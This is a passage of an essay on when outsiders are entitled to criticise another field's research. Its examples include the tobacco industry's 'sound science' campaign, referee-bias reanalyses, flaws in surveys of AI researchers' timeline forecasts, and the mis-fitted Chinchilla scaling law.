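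The remedy is to ask whether the critic would apply the same argument to everything else. Alexander doesn't mind Shalizi's criticism of intelligence tests, because Shalizi is just as hard on every other subject. He does object to people who readily discuss the crime rate, which also combines different things into one number, but demand a perfect statistical proof before anyone may mention IQ.

An outsider can often apply this test without knowing the subject, by swapping "helps" and "hurts" and asking whether the critic would still complain. But unequal standards aren't always unfair. Physicists were right to demand more evidence for faster-than-light neutrinos than for a particle their theory predicted, and it takes some knowledge of physics to see why. A critic's inconsistency also doesn't make the criticism false.

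### "Sound science"

The tobacco company Philip Morris tried to get epidemiology to adopt a standard that suited it. Ong and Glantz (2001), in *Constructing "sound science" and "good epidemiology"*, reconstructed the campaign from internal industry documents, and UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001) summarises their findings. In the 1990s the company hired public relations firms to help set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which was meant to look like a grassroots group of scientists and policymakers. In Europe it promoted a set of "Good Epidemiology Practices", adapted from a proposal by American chemical manufacturers. Between 1994 and 2000, seminars on these practices took place in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China, and the documents connect Philip Morris to all of them.

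One proposed standard was to reject any evidence that did not show at least a doubling of risk. According to *The Science for Profit Model*, secondhand smoke multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 1.2 and of heart disease by about 1.3.

The rule has a reasonable basis. By Cornfield's argument, a hidden common cause needs to be only 1.3 times as common among exposed people to explain a ratio of 1.3, so Philip Morris's objection was more plausible than Fisher's objection to a tenfold risk. But a possible common cause is a reason to look for one, and the rule would have rejected the evidence whether or not anyone found one. It would also have hidden some large harms. If a disease kills 1,000 of every 100,000 people who avoid smoke, a ratio of 1.3 means 300 more deaths among every 100,000 who don't.

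Such a rule does not mention tobacco. A scientist could have proposed it in good faith, and an outsider who read only the rule could not have told that its sponsor already knew which findings it would exclude.

Campaigners on the other side have faced a similar charge. Phillips (2007), in *Warning*, introduces two articles that an epidemiology journal received after asking for papers on political threats to the field. The editors had expected complaints about industry and government, but every submission was about anti-tobacco activists. Phillips adds a third such story from personal experience and takes the submissions as a sign that influential activists are willing to damage legitimate research. That may be true, but the submissions came only from people who chose to write in.

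## When an outsider is entitled to criticise, and to claim what

Philip Morris chose its standard to suit its product, but critics with no such motive can still judge questions they don't understand. They need good enough grounds for the particular claim they make about another field's work. Nathan Ballantyne, in his theory of trespassing, broadly holds that experts may seldom trust their own judgment outside their field.

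### Ballantyne's three defences

Ballantyne's principle applies to experts who accept a claim and then realise that another field has evidence about it, or skills for interpreting that evidence, which they lack. This gives them a reason to be less confident, unless they have grounds for thinking that the gap does no harm, which Ballantyne calls a defence. The reason to be less confident is not evidence against the claim. If you learn that your thermometer is broken, you should doubt the reading, but you have no reason to think it's warmer than the thermometer shows.

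One defence is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne accepts this for astrology, whose practitioners have skills that he lacks but no reliable method. It is risky in less obvious cases, because seeing that a field is worthless takes some knowledge of it, and researchers are quick to dismiss work they don't do themselves. (Ballantyne works on the theory of knowledge, and has lost count of the philosophers who have told him that one of its best-known problems was a waste of time.)

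Another defence is that the expert's own evidence is conclusive. Ballantyne finds this hard to believe about a question people are still debating, since a conclusive argument should have ended the debate. That is a good reply to a physicist who claims to have settled the problem of free will, but it has little force against someone who multiplies 60 by 7,000, because nobody had checked the product, let alone debated it.

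Ballantyne expects trespassers to defend themselves most often by saying that their skills transfer. The biologist Richard Dawkins, for example, has questioned what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists lack. Ballantyne has two main doubts about this defence. First, newcomers have no track record in the field. Success in their own field is a poor substitute, because small changes of subject or setting can stop people from applying what they know. A classical pianist who claims to play jazz like Oscar Peterson should demonstrate it by playing jazz. Second, newcomers lack background knowledge. The skills they hope to bring are often general habits such as looking for alternative explanations, which is hard to do without knowing what the alternatives might be. Even if all their skills transferred, they would still lack the field's evidence.

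Ballantyne allows methodological critics more in two footnotes than in the main text. One is the remark about Socrates, that spotting an inconsistency may take no competence in the field. The other is about experts who say only what follows if another field shows something to be true. Ballantyne treats such a conditional claim as part of the expert's own field. A statistician can therefore say "if several of these readings came from the same patient, the margin of error is probably too narrow" without trespassing on medicine. These footnotes cover much of what methodological critics do, but they don't entitle anyone to say what a treatment does.

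### Borrowed authority

Ballantyne's principle concerns what trespassers should believe. DiPaolo (2022) thinks trespassing is wrong because of what it does to other people. In his view, trespassers abuse their authority as experts and neglect the vulnerability of novices, who have to trust experts and often can't tell where an expert's competence ends. This helps explain why it was worse for Linus Pauling to promote vitamin C than for a neighbour to do so. His account also applies to trespassers who never notice that they have left their field.

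Readers may trust a methodological critic's claims on subjects outside the critic's expertise because the critic is skilled within it. A professor of statistics who calls a reported average impossible is speaking as an expert. If the professor adds that the treatment doesn't work, many readers will give both statements the same weight. One of the 47 climate scientists interviewed for *Advocacy* complained of people who "fluidly move across boundaries" without saying which areas they have expertise in. But the interviewees also found it hard to say where expertise ends. Some thought their training let them speak about neighbouring fields with less authority than a specialist but much more than a layperson.

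Disclaiming expertise may not be enough to entitle an outsider to criticise. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, argues that expert witnesses still trespass if they merely add that they aren't speaking as experts on some point. That seems right for a courtroom, where the jury hears from the witness only because the court has accepted them as an expert. A conditional criticism is better than a disclaimer, because "I'm no doctor, but this drug doesn't work" still asserts that the drug doesn't work, whereas "If the patients knew which pill they had, this comparison is unreliable" leaves open whether it works.

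### Neighbours and guardrails

A clinical ethicist objects that Ballantyne treats fields as separate territories, where every stranger is a threat until proven otherwise. Many fields overlap, and some lie entirely inside others. A haematologist in charge of a patient may rightly reject an oncologist's advice to do a bone marrow transplant because the patient can't absorb enough food to be fit for one. An estate agent who has seen many sales may spot a mistake in a lender's mortgage documents, and the lender shouldn't dismiss it. On this view, people may speak with authority in a neighbouring field on matters that their own expertise also covers. A hospital lawyer who helped to draft the policy on brain death can explain its criteria, but shouldn't comment on the ventilator settings.

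Statistics overlaps with nearly every field that collects data, so this argument justifies a good deal of methodological criticism. The overlap usually includes the calculations and much of the study design, but much less of the knowledge needed to judge what an instrument records or how large an effect should be. Critics need to know the limits of their competence, which a statistics course won't teach them.

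Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers can claim relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that this doesn't justify the trespassing. A justified trespasser also needs what they call the guardrails, a sense of how, and to whom, to defer. By deference they mean taking a field's opinions and the shape of its debates very seriously, and being careful about dissent. This sense is mostly know-how that comes from long experience in the field, so trespassers almost always lack it.

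Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, suggests that outsiders can't easily judge whether experts in a field rely on one another too much. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they have merely followed one another, so people who reject a consensus often blame groupthink. But scientists have to rely on one another. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and probably ignores whole lines of research because colleagues have given up on them. The healthy amount of reliance differs between fields such as glaciology and computational linguistics, and Levy thinks only someone with real expertise in a field can tell how much is healthy there.

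Deference in Levy and Varley's sense leaves room for dissent. Simpson and Handfield (2025) take Levy's book *Bad Beliefs* to say that it is rational to defer to experts without question, but Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, replies that they badly mischaracterise his view. Deference also matters more for some criticisms than for others. A critic can identify an impossible total without knowing the wider debate, but anyone judging the hockey stick needed to know about the other reconstructions, which someone with a feel for the field would have asked about early on.

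### Knowing a field without working in it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans describe several levels of knowledge between ignorance and full expertise in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). People with contributory expertise can do a field's work. People with interactional expertise can't do the work, but they can discuss it fluently because they have spent a long time talking with those who do it. People with primary source knowledge have only read the field's papers.

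Collins spent decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves. In a test that Nature reported in 2006, he and one of these physicists answered the same seven questions, and nine other specialists tried to tell from the answers who was the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins.

An outsider who reads only the published papers may take seriously a claim that specialists have dismissed. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber co-wrote a paper that reported evidence of gravitational waves. It looked like any other journal article, but most specialists had stopped believing Weber's results about twenty years earlier, and Collins found that hardly any of them had read the paper.

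People can also have contributory expertise without credentials. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on hill farms in Cumbria, in northern England. Government scientists spread a mineral on the ground to see whether it would keep the caesium out of the grass, and put sheep in fenced plots to measure the effect. The farmers objected that hill sheep don't thrive when fenced in, so the results would be no good. According to the sociologist Brian Wynne, the scientists later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. The farmers were outsiders to radiation science, but their criticism was domain-dependent because it relied on knowledge of sheep, which they had more of than the scientists did.

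### Does skill in method carry over?

Ballantyne's doubts about transfer come from psychology experiments, though some of them did find it. In 1941 boys in Cincinnati shot at a target under water. When researchers changed the depth, boys who had heard how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit the target than boys who hadn't. Other experiments found much less transfer. In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak told people about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. Most then failed to see that a doctor could destroy a tumour in the same way, with many weak rays that meet at one point. Many more did after a hint that the story might help.

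Methodological critics have, in effect, already been given the hint, since someone who searches papers for impossible averages doesn't need reminding that the GRIM test might apply. They are more likely to apply a method where it doesn't fit, which psychologists call overzealous transfer. In one study, researchers asked schoolchildren how old a ship's captain is if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on his ship. About three quarters answered with a number. A boy who had answered 36 said it was easy because "I only had to add". A critic who runs GRIM on an average of several hundred ratings is making a more sophisticated version of the same mistake.

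Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that a century of research on transfer has been inconclusive because it compared very different things. They list nine ways cases of transfer can differ. Three concern what people carry over, and six concern the context, including the subject, the place, the time that has passed and the purpose. They think it makes no sense to estimate a single effect size for transfer. Substantial evidence shows that transfer happens under some conditions, but many of the conditions that matter most have not been tested.

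This makes some of Ballantyne's examples less discouraging for methodological critics. Brazilian children who could do sums while selling peanuts in the street failed at similar sums on paper at school, but nearly everything about their situation had changed. When a statistician turns from psychology papers to nutrition papers, little changes except the subject, because the task is still to read an article and look for mistakes.

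The most relevant experiment is probably the one in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988). It tested graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan. In one question, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by pointing out that crime has fallen by 12%. Students had to choose the fact that would most weaken this defence. The right answer was that crime had fallen by 18% in the two nearest cities of similar size.

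After two years, the psychology students had improved a great deal on such questions and the medical students had also improved, but the law and chemistry students showed no significant change. Lehman and colleagues' explanation is that psychologists and doctors have to deal with uncertain events and causes that are hard to separate, whereas chemists mostly don't in their early training. They then compared first-year and third-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles.

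| Field of study | First-year students | Third-year students | Number of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, social-science branches | 40.5% correct | 64.2% correct | 17 and 15 |
| Psychology, natural-science branches | 47.4% correct | 36.1% correct | 8 and 9 |
| Chemistry | 29.0% correct | 33.8% correct | 31 and 25 |

Only the change in the top row is statistically significant, and the groups are small. Still, training in method seems to help people reason about matters outside their field, provided their own field has the same kinds of problem. But even the best group got more than a third of the answers wrong. The published sample questions are also multiple choice, so they list the right objection, which a critic reading a paper would have to think of unaided.

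Thompson, Rosenblum and Koslowski (1998), in *Is Formal Training Really Formal?*, suspected that besides a general rule to look for alternative explanations, the students might have learned which particular things tend to go wrong in social science, which was largely what the test covered. Thompson and colleagues taught some first-year undergraduates about a specific problem, such as that people who volunteer for a study may differ from those who don't, and taught others only the general rule. When the students then criticised summaries of flawed and sound studies, those taught only the rule did look for alternatives, but they were less accurate, and their alternatives weren't always the ones in the study. The findings were preliminary, but they fit the history of the smoking debate, where it was much easier to propose a hidden common cause than to name one that explained the evidence.

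The forum post *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* is more optimistic. It argues that someone who understands statistics and experimental design can interpret some areas of medicine and most social science with only a little background, such as the usual effect sizes, which they can look up. Gelman and Carlin did find their figures on sex ratios in published work, but a critic has to suspect a problem before looking anything up.

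Expertise doesn't guarantee a particular answer either. In *Many analysts, one data set* (Silberzahn and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimates, as odds ratios, ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of variables to adjust for. Their expertise, which was mostly in data analysis rather than football, didn't readily explain the differences, and neither did their prior beliefs or other analysts' ratings of their work. *Same data, different analysts*, a larger study in ecology and evolutionary biology, also found substantial variation.

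If two of the 29 teams are picked at random, the chance that one found a significant effect and the other didn't is

2 × (20/29) × (9/28) = 44%.

An outsider who reanalyses a study and gets a different answer has not, by that alone, shown that the original was wrong. But insiders can't dismiss the reanalysis just because an outsider did it.

Even statisticians make mistakes that others catch. In 2025 the psychologist Richard Morey wrote that people should stop using tests for suspicious patterns in a body of research until experts in statistics have vetted them properly. Lakens (2025), in *Why we should stop using statistical techniques that have not been adequately vetted*, objects that it is hard to say who those experts are. Two statisticians developed a popular correction for unpublished studies, but it didn't work as they had said. When a team of biostatisticians proposed a new kind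 of p-value, Lakens and another psychologist pointed out that it closely resembled an existing test and had worse properties. Lakens concludes that it's difficult to predict where the most damaging criticism will come from. That is a good argument against requiring critics to have credentials, but it doesn't show that most outside criticism is sound.

### Four claims about red cards

How much a critic needs to know depends on the claim. Suppose someone who knows statistics but not football reads an analysis of the red-card data that gives a ratio of 1.31 and makes no adjustment for players' positions. The critic could make any of these claims, from weakest to strongest:

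| Claim | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A question | "Did you consider what positions the players had?" | A careful reading of the paper |
| A conditional criticism | "If dark-skinned players are more often defenders, and defenders get more red cards, position explains part of the difference." | Sound reasoning from the assumption |
| A size | "Allowing for position lowers the ratio from 1.31 to 1.17." | Facts about football and about the data |
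| A replacement conclusion | "Referees aren't biased." | The other evidence on the question |

Asking a question requires the least, but a question can mislead if it contains a false assumption. One example in the comments on the forum post is a conspiracy theorist who asks whether burning jet fuel is hot enough to melt the steel in the World Trade Center. It isn't, but steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point, so an investigator would ask whether the fire was hot enough to weaken it. People with a question should first check whether the paper answers it, then ask someone who might know. If they ask in public, they should publicise the answer too.

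A critic who makes a conditional criticism must be right that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Someone else should check that inference, because critics make mistakes even in their own field, as McIntyre and McKitrick did when their program left out a step. The critic must also state every assumption that matters, which for GRIM means more than whole-number answers. The critic should check any assumption that is easy to check, by reading the methods section or asking the authors or another insider. A critic who thinks an assumption is probably false shouldn't publish the criticism without saying so, because readers will assume there is some reason to take the assumption seriously. The headline must also state the condition, since that is where it is most likely to be left out.

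To say how far the result moves, the critic needs numbers. Suppose 45% of dark-skinned players and 30% of light-skinned players are defenders, and defenders get red cards at twice the rate of other players. If nothing else differed, dark-skinned players would get red cards more often by the ratio

(1 + 0.45) / (1 + 0.30) = 1.12.

Red cards are rare, so an odds ratio is nearly the same as a ratio of rates, and dividing 1.31 by 1.12 leaves about 1.17. For position to explain the whole difference, defenders would have to get red cards more than six times as often as other players. Anyone can do this arithmetic, but the 45%, the 30% and the doubled rate are invented. Replacing them with realistic figures takes data or some knowledge of football.

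The critic also has to know what the data record. The researchers chose players from the top divisions of four countries in the 2012–13 season, but counted red cards from their whole careers. A critic who adjusts for a player's club is therefore using his club from that season, although he may have got most of his red cards elsewhere. A critic could easily miss this and report a precise but wrong correction. Critics who estimate the size of an error should show how the estimate changes under other reasonable assumptions, and ask an insider which assumptions are reasonable. If they can't do that, they can still give worst-case bounds, though these may be too wide to be very informative.

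A critic needs far more evidence to conclude instead that referees aren't biased. Even if position explained the whole difference in this analysis, referees might still be biased. The data don't record how players behaved, so one group might have committed fewer serious fouls and still received as many red cards. There may also be other studies of referees, and ignoring them would be the statistician's fallacy. The critic could more safely say that the data don't settle the question. Even that is a claim about the size of the flaw's effect, since it implies that the flaw removes most of the support the study seemed to give.

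An outsider who wants to offer a replacement conclusion should either learn the field or work with people who know it. Ballantyne compares such collaboration to an easement, a right to cross someone else's land. If a colleague from the other field tests the outsider's answer and thinks it sounds right, the outsider has more reason to believe it. But as Ballantyne notes, the outsider may not be able to tell whether that colleague is representative of the field. So it seems wise to ask more than one insider, including someone likely to disagree.

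People in medicine disagree about how much say insiders should have. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long* suggests that trespassing is a factor in Canada's breast screening guidelines. (CNBSS was a large Canadian trial in which mammograms did not reduce deaths.) Kidney specialists chaired the guideline panel in 2011 and 2018, and it had no radiologist, breast surgeon or oncologist. Specialists in those fields could contribute mainly through an emailed form. One reason to keep them off the panel is that people who earn a living from screening have an interest in the answer. But a form is a poor way of finding out what they know, and a panel could question them at length without giving them a vote.

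Sometimes insiders have no settled answer for outsiders to defer to. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* (2020) argues that experts in other fields had different duties towards the coronavirus than towards established medical questions. Conduct that would be irresponsible over vaccinations "may be obligatory with regard to the coronavirus". This seems right for asking questions and pointing out errors, which are most useful while people are still making up their minds. It is a weaker argument for offering replacement conclusions, because although specialists know less than usual about a new disease, outsiders know no more than usual.

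## Outside criticism of surveys of AI researchers

Nobody has a good record of predicting when machines will outperform people at all work, because it hasn't happened yet. People who want a date often ask AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the best-known survey of this kind, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The group wrote to everyone it could find who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 people answered. Critics can object that the answers contradict each other, that most of the researchers contacted didn't reply, or that building AI doesn't teach anyone to predict it.

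In a newer kind of survey, the Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel, called LEAP, every month. The first report on the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. The institute also questions members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the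 median year is 2050 (2047 for superforecasters). Readers can easily overlook that condition, but multiplying the medians gives a chance of only about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050, and the chance passes 50% some time between then and 2065.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

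### Every task and every occupation

The AI Impacts survey asked some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The years below are when the average of the individual forecasts reaches a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
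|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

If an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations can't be later than the date for tasks. This objection still holds when the subject is changed, since a firm that has delivered every brick has also delivered every pallet of bricks. But it assumes that an occupation is only a set of tasks. Someone who thinks a surgeon's job is more than its tasks could consistently give a later date for occupations, though probably not 69 years later.

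The gap between tasks and occupations also appears in the raw answers for 2023, so the averaging didn't create it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that among people asked directly how many years it would take to reach an even chance, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations.

The gap is much harder to explain. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says the occupation estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Firms can take decades to adopt a technology, so deployment could explain the gap if some respondents ignored the instruction. They may have, but that is a guess about the respondents, and the review presents it as a fact about the question, an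 error that anyone who had read the wording could have caught.

The wording suggests two other explanations. One is that only the task question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. For the next ten years, the average answers were 18.3% for tasks and 6.0% for occupations. If the two events are the same and the missing assumption accounts for the whole difference, the chance of avoiding a disruption can be at most about 6.0/18.3, or a third. AI researchers would then have to put the chance of a major disruption within a decade at about two-thirds or more, which very few people believe.

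The other possibility is that the earlier questions influenced the answers. Before the question about all occupations, people had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about the hardest job to automate, they may have given a later date for all occupations. This is plausible, but testing it requires an experiment. A specialist in questionnaire design could ask a random subset of people the question about all occupations without the earlier questions and see whether the gap shrinks. Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap".

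The format of the question mattered too, even when the definition stayed the same. Half the respondents gave the year in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance for fixed numbers of years. For every task, the first format put the even chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. (About 200 people also gave probabilities that fell as the time allowed grew, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues discarded those answers, and give the number of people as 206 in one place and 196 in another.)

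Because the two dates differ so much, people can choose which one to cite. Adamczewski looked at 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the date for tasks, and the seventh gave both. Adamczewski would therefore pool the answers to the two questions, which yields a 50% chance by 2073. But if people misunderstood one of the questions, pooling mixes a good measure with a bad one. Adamczewski fairly replies that Grace and colleagues already pool the two formats, which also conflict. It still seems better to report both dates, at least until someone has run the experiment. A footnote in the same analysis mentions a bleaker reading, that expert opinion on this question is "undefined or unstable".

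LEAP's definition of AGI mentions both tasks and occupations, so its panelists don't answer a second question that could reveal a contradiction. This makes the result tidier, but it also means readers can't check for the contradictory answers that exposed the problem in the older survey.

### The 85% who didn't answer

Of the 20,066 addresses that Grace and colleagues wrote to, 18,459 worked, so the 2,778 replies make a response rate of 15%. One of their most quoted results is that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. If nothing is known about the people who didn't reply, the share among everyone they contacted could be anywhere from

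0.15 × 38% = 6% to 6% + 85% = 91%.

The worst case is even worse for dates. More than half of the group did not respond, so the median date for the whole group could be anywhere from next year to never.

Bostrom and Müller (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reprint a letter they sent to the hundred most cited people in AI for their survey of 2012 and 2013. They wrote that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". Hardly any survey could meet that standard. Grace and colleagues correctly point out that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size, but results can still be biased at that rate.

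The surveyors also did much to limit the bias. They paid respondents $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after a pilot showed that payment substantially increased participation. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, although it linked to their earlier surveys, where recipients could learn more.

Then they compared public information about 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the others, and women 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. Most of these traits had no statistically significant link with people's answers about advanced AI. Among the forecasts of dates, the main exception was that people who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to master every task 11 years sooner. But the comparison by citations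 used four groups of only 53 to 63 people, so it could easily have missed a difference of several years.

The traits are also only a proxy for whether people with different opinions were equally likely to reply, which is what matters. Suppose 20% of the worried researchers and 13% of the rest replied. The overall response rate would still be 15%, but the true share of worried researchers would be about 28% instead of 38%. A difference of that size is plausible, because the 61% figure implies that only about 10% of people in industry replied.

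Grace and colleagues have one more check, which comes closer to opinions. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed campaigners can't have dominated the survey. One can work out how much this group could matter. If every one of them was among the 38%, leaving them all out would reduce the figure to

(38 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3) = 31%.

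That is reassuring about enthusiasts, but it doesn't help with researchers who threw the invitation away because they think such questions are silly.

The checks make a wildly wrong result unlikely, but it could still be off by perhaps ten percentage points. A survey statistician could reduce this uncertainty by choosing a few hundred of the researchers who didn't respond at random and contacting them by telephone, or offering them more money, until nearly all had answered. Knowing how to train a neural network would help little with this follow-up.

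When the forecast date for AI performing every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, part of the change could have come from different people replying. A standing panel avoids this problem by surveying the same people again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that returned to people who had answered in 2016, apparently the first to do so. LEAP routinely surveys the same people. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. Because the same people answered both times, their views must have changed, although those who dropped out may have thought differently.

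### Forecasts, impressions or attitudes

*Forecasting AI Progress* calls its respondents' answers forecasts, beliefs and attitudes. The choice of word matters because an attitude is a fact about the person who holds it and can't be scored against events the way a forecast can. The London team said explicitly that the value of its answers "lay not in their predictive power" but in showing what worries the people closest to the technology.

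The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey drew criticism over a similar distinction. In the first survey, the institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, pointed out that a predicted share of the panel is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 23% of the vote doesn't give that candidate a 23% chance of winning. Making this criticism requires reading the question in the appendix, but no knowledge of AI. A comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the institute then changed the wording in its report. The probability the experts would have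 given is still unknown because the institute hadn't asked them for it.

Many answers to the AI Impacts survey may be quick impressions. Respondents had about 15 minutes for the whole questionnaire, and only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when machines would reach human level. The large effects of wording also suggest this, since a considered forecast shouldn't double when the format changes. But people who think hard about a question can also be sensitive to wording, so these effects are suggestive evidence at best.

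Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. AI researchers are themselves outsiders on a question about the 2040s. They have much of the relevant evidence, but most have had no practice in turning it into probabilities and checking how often they were right. They aren't overstepping by answering a survey, but it would be a mistake to treat their answers as the verdict of a field that has tested its forecasting methods. Superforecasters know how to forecast but usually know much less about AI.

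People who study forecasting could settle part of this by scoring the answers as events come in. The early results are poor. In December 2024, AI Impacts ran its survey again, with over 1,000 researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would first solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. LEAP's experts, answering a differently worded question, had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

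Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Nearly everyone had underestimated it, but AI experts came closer than superforecasters. This suggests that knowing the technology helps somewhat in predicting it. However, all the questions covered the same period, in which AI sped up. Anyone who leaned towards fast progress would have done well on most of them, so they are closer to a single test than to a dozen independent ones. The experts may just have been more optimistic about AI, and by the spring of 2026 the superforecasters were giving an earlier date for AGI than the experts were.

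A better test would need many questions over many years, including some where progress was slower than expected. The AI Impacts survey could supply part of it, because it also asked when AI would be able to do 39 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Respondents expected all but six to be feasible within ten years, so a forecasting researcher could score those predictions long before 2047. It is unclear whether skill at predicting when robots will fold laundry carries over to predicting human extinction. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on whether the question came with examples of other unlikely events.

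Researchers' skill at forecasting matters much less when a survey asks what they want. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Respondents are the best authorities on what they favour, but the result could still be misleading if people who want to slow down were keener to reply. Opinion may well have shifted since the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 35% chose "somewhat slower" or "much slower" progress, but that survey asked which speed would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. The 69-year gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is a reason not to assume that this difference in wording is harmless.

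## Outside criticism of extrapolations of AI progress

Forecasters can fit a formula to past results and extend it to more computing power or a later year, instead of asking researchers to predict dates. An outsider can often check the fitting without knowing anything about AI. Judging whether the trend will continue is harder.

### Six hundred thousand training runs

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published a rule for dividing computing power between the size of a language model and the amount of text it learns from. Size is the number of parameters, N, which are the values that training adjusts. Text comes in tokens, D, which are words or pieces of words. The *loss*, L, measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. To the results of more than 400 training runs, the team fitted the formula

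L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The computing power a run needs, C, is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed C, the loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^a, where

a = β/(α + β).

If a is 0.5, a laboratory with 100 times the computing power should build a model 10 times as large and train it on 10 times as much text. The team used its results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter. The formula became known as the Chinchilla scaling law.

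Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *a* in three ways. For the third, which fit the formula directly, they reported an interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chinchilla Scaling* that such a narrow interval is implausible. They worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, so they knew the field but were outsiders to the experiment.

The critics recovered 245 of the runs from a published graph, by reading the position and colour of each dot in the file. They set five aside and fitted the formula to the other 240. Their 80% interval for a was about 0.05 wide. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so 500 runs would give about

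0.05 × √(240/500) = 0.035.

The reported interval was 0.001 wide, about 35 times too narrow. To get it honestly, one would need 50² = 2,500 times as many runs as the critics had, or 600,000, and Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. (The critique prints this sum as 240 × 2116, which is only about 508,000. The 2,116 is 46 squared, and 46 is the ratio before rounding to 50. Either total makes the point.)

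The square-root rule is content-neutral, but it gives only how the width changes with the number of runs. The critics needed the scatter in the results to know how wide the interval should be for 240 runs. If the runs had followed the formula almost perfectly, 400 might have been enough. Outsiders could find one warning sign without any data, because Hoffmann's team had left more exact values of α and β, 0.3392 and 0.2849, in the paper's source file. These give a = 0.4565, which lies outside the team's own interval.

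The paper contained two mistakes. The first was rounding β to 0.28, which raises the last term of the formula from 0.30 to 0.34 for 100 billion tokens, so the printed formula fits the data badly. The second was in the fitting. The program adjusts the five constants step by step and stops when the improvements become small. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, and the program stopped too soon. To find the interval, the team had refitted the formula to many resampled versions of the data. Each time the program stopped close to where it had started, so the answers hardly varied. The critics had detected the problem from a graph, but they could be sure of the cause only when one of the original lead authors confirmed it after the critique came out.

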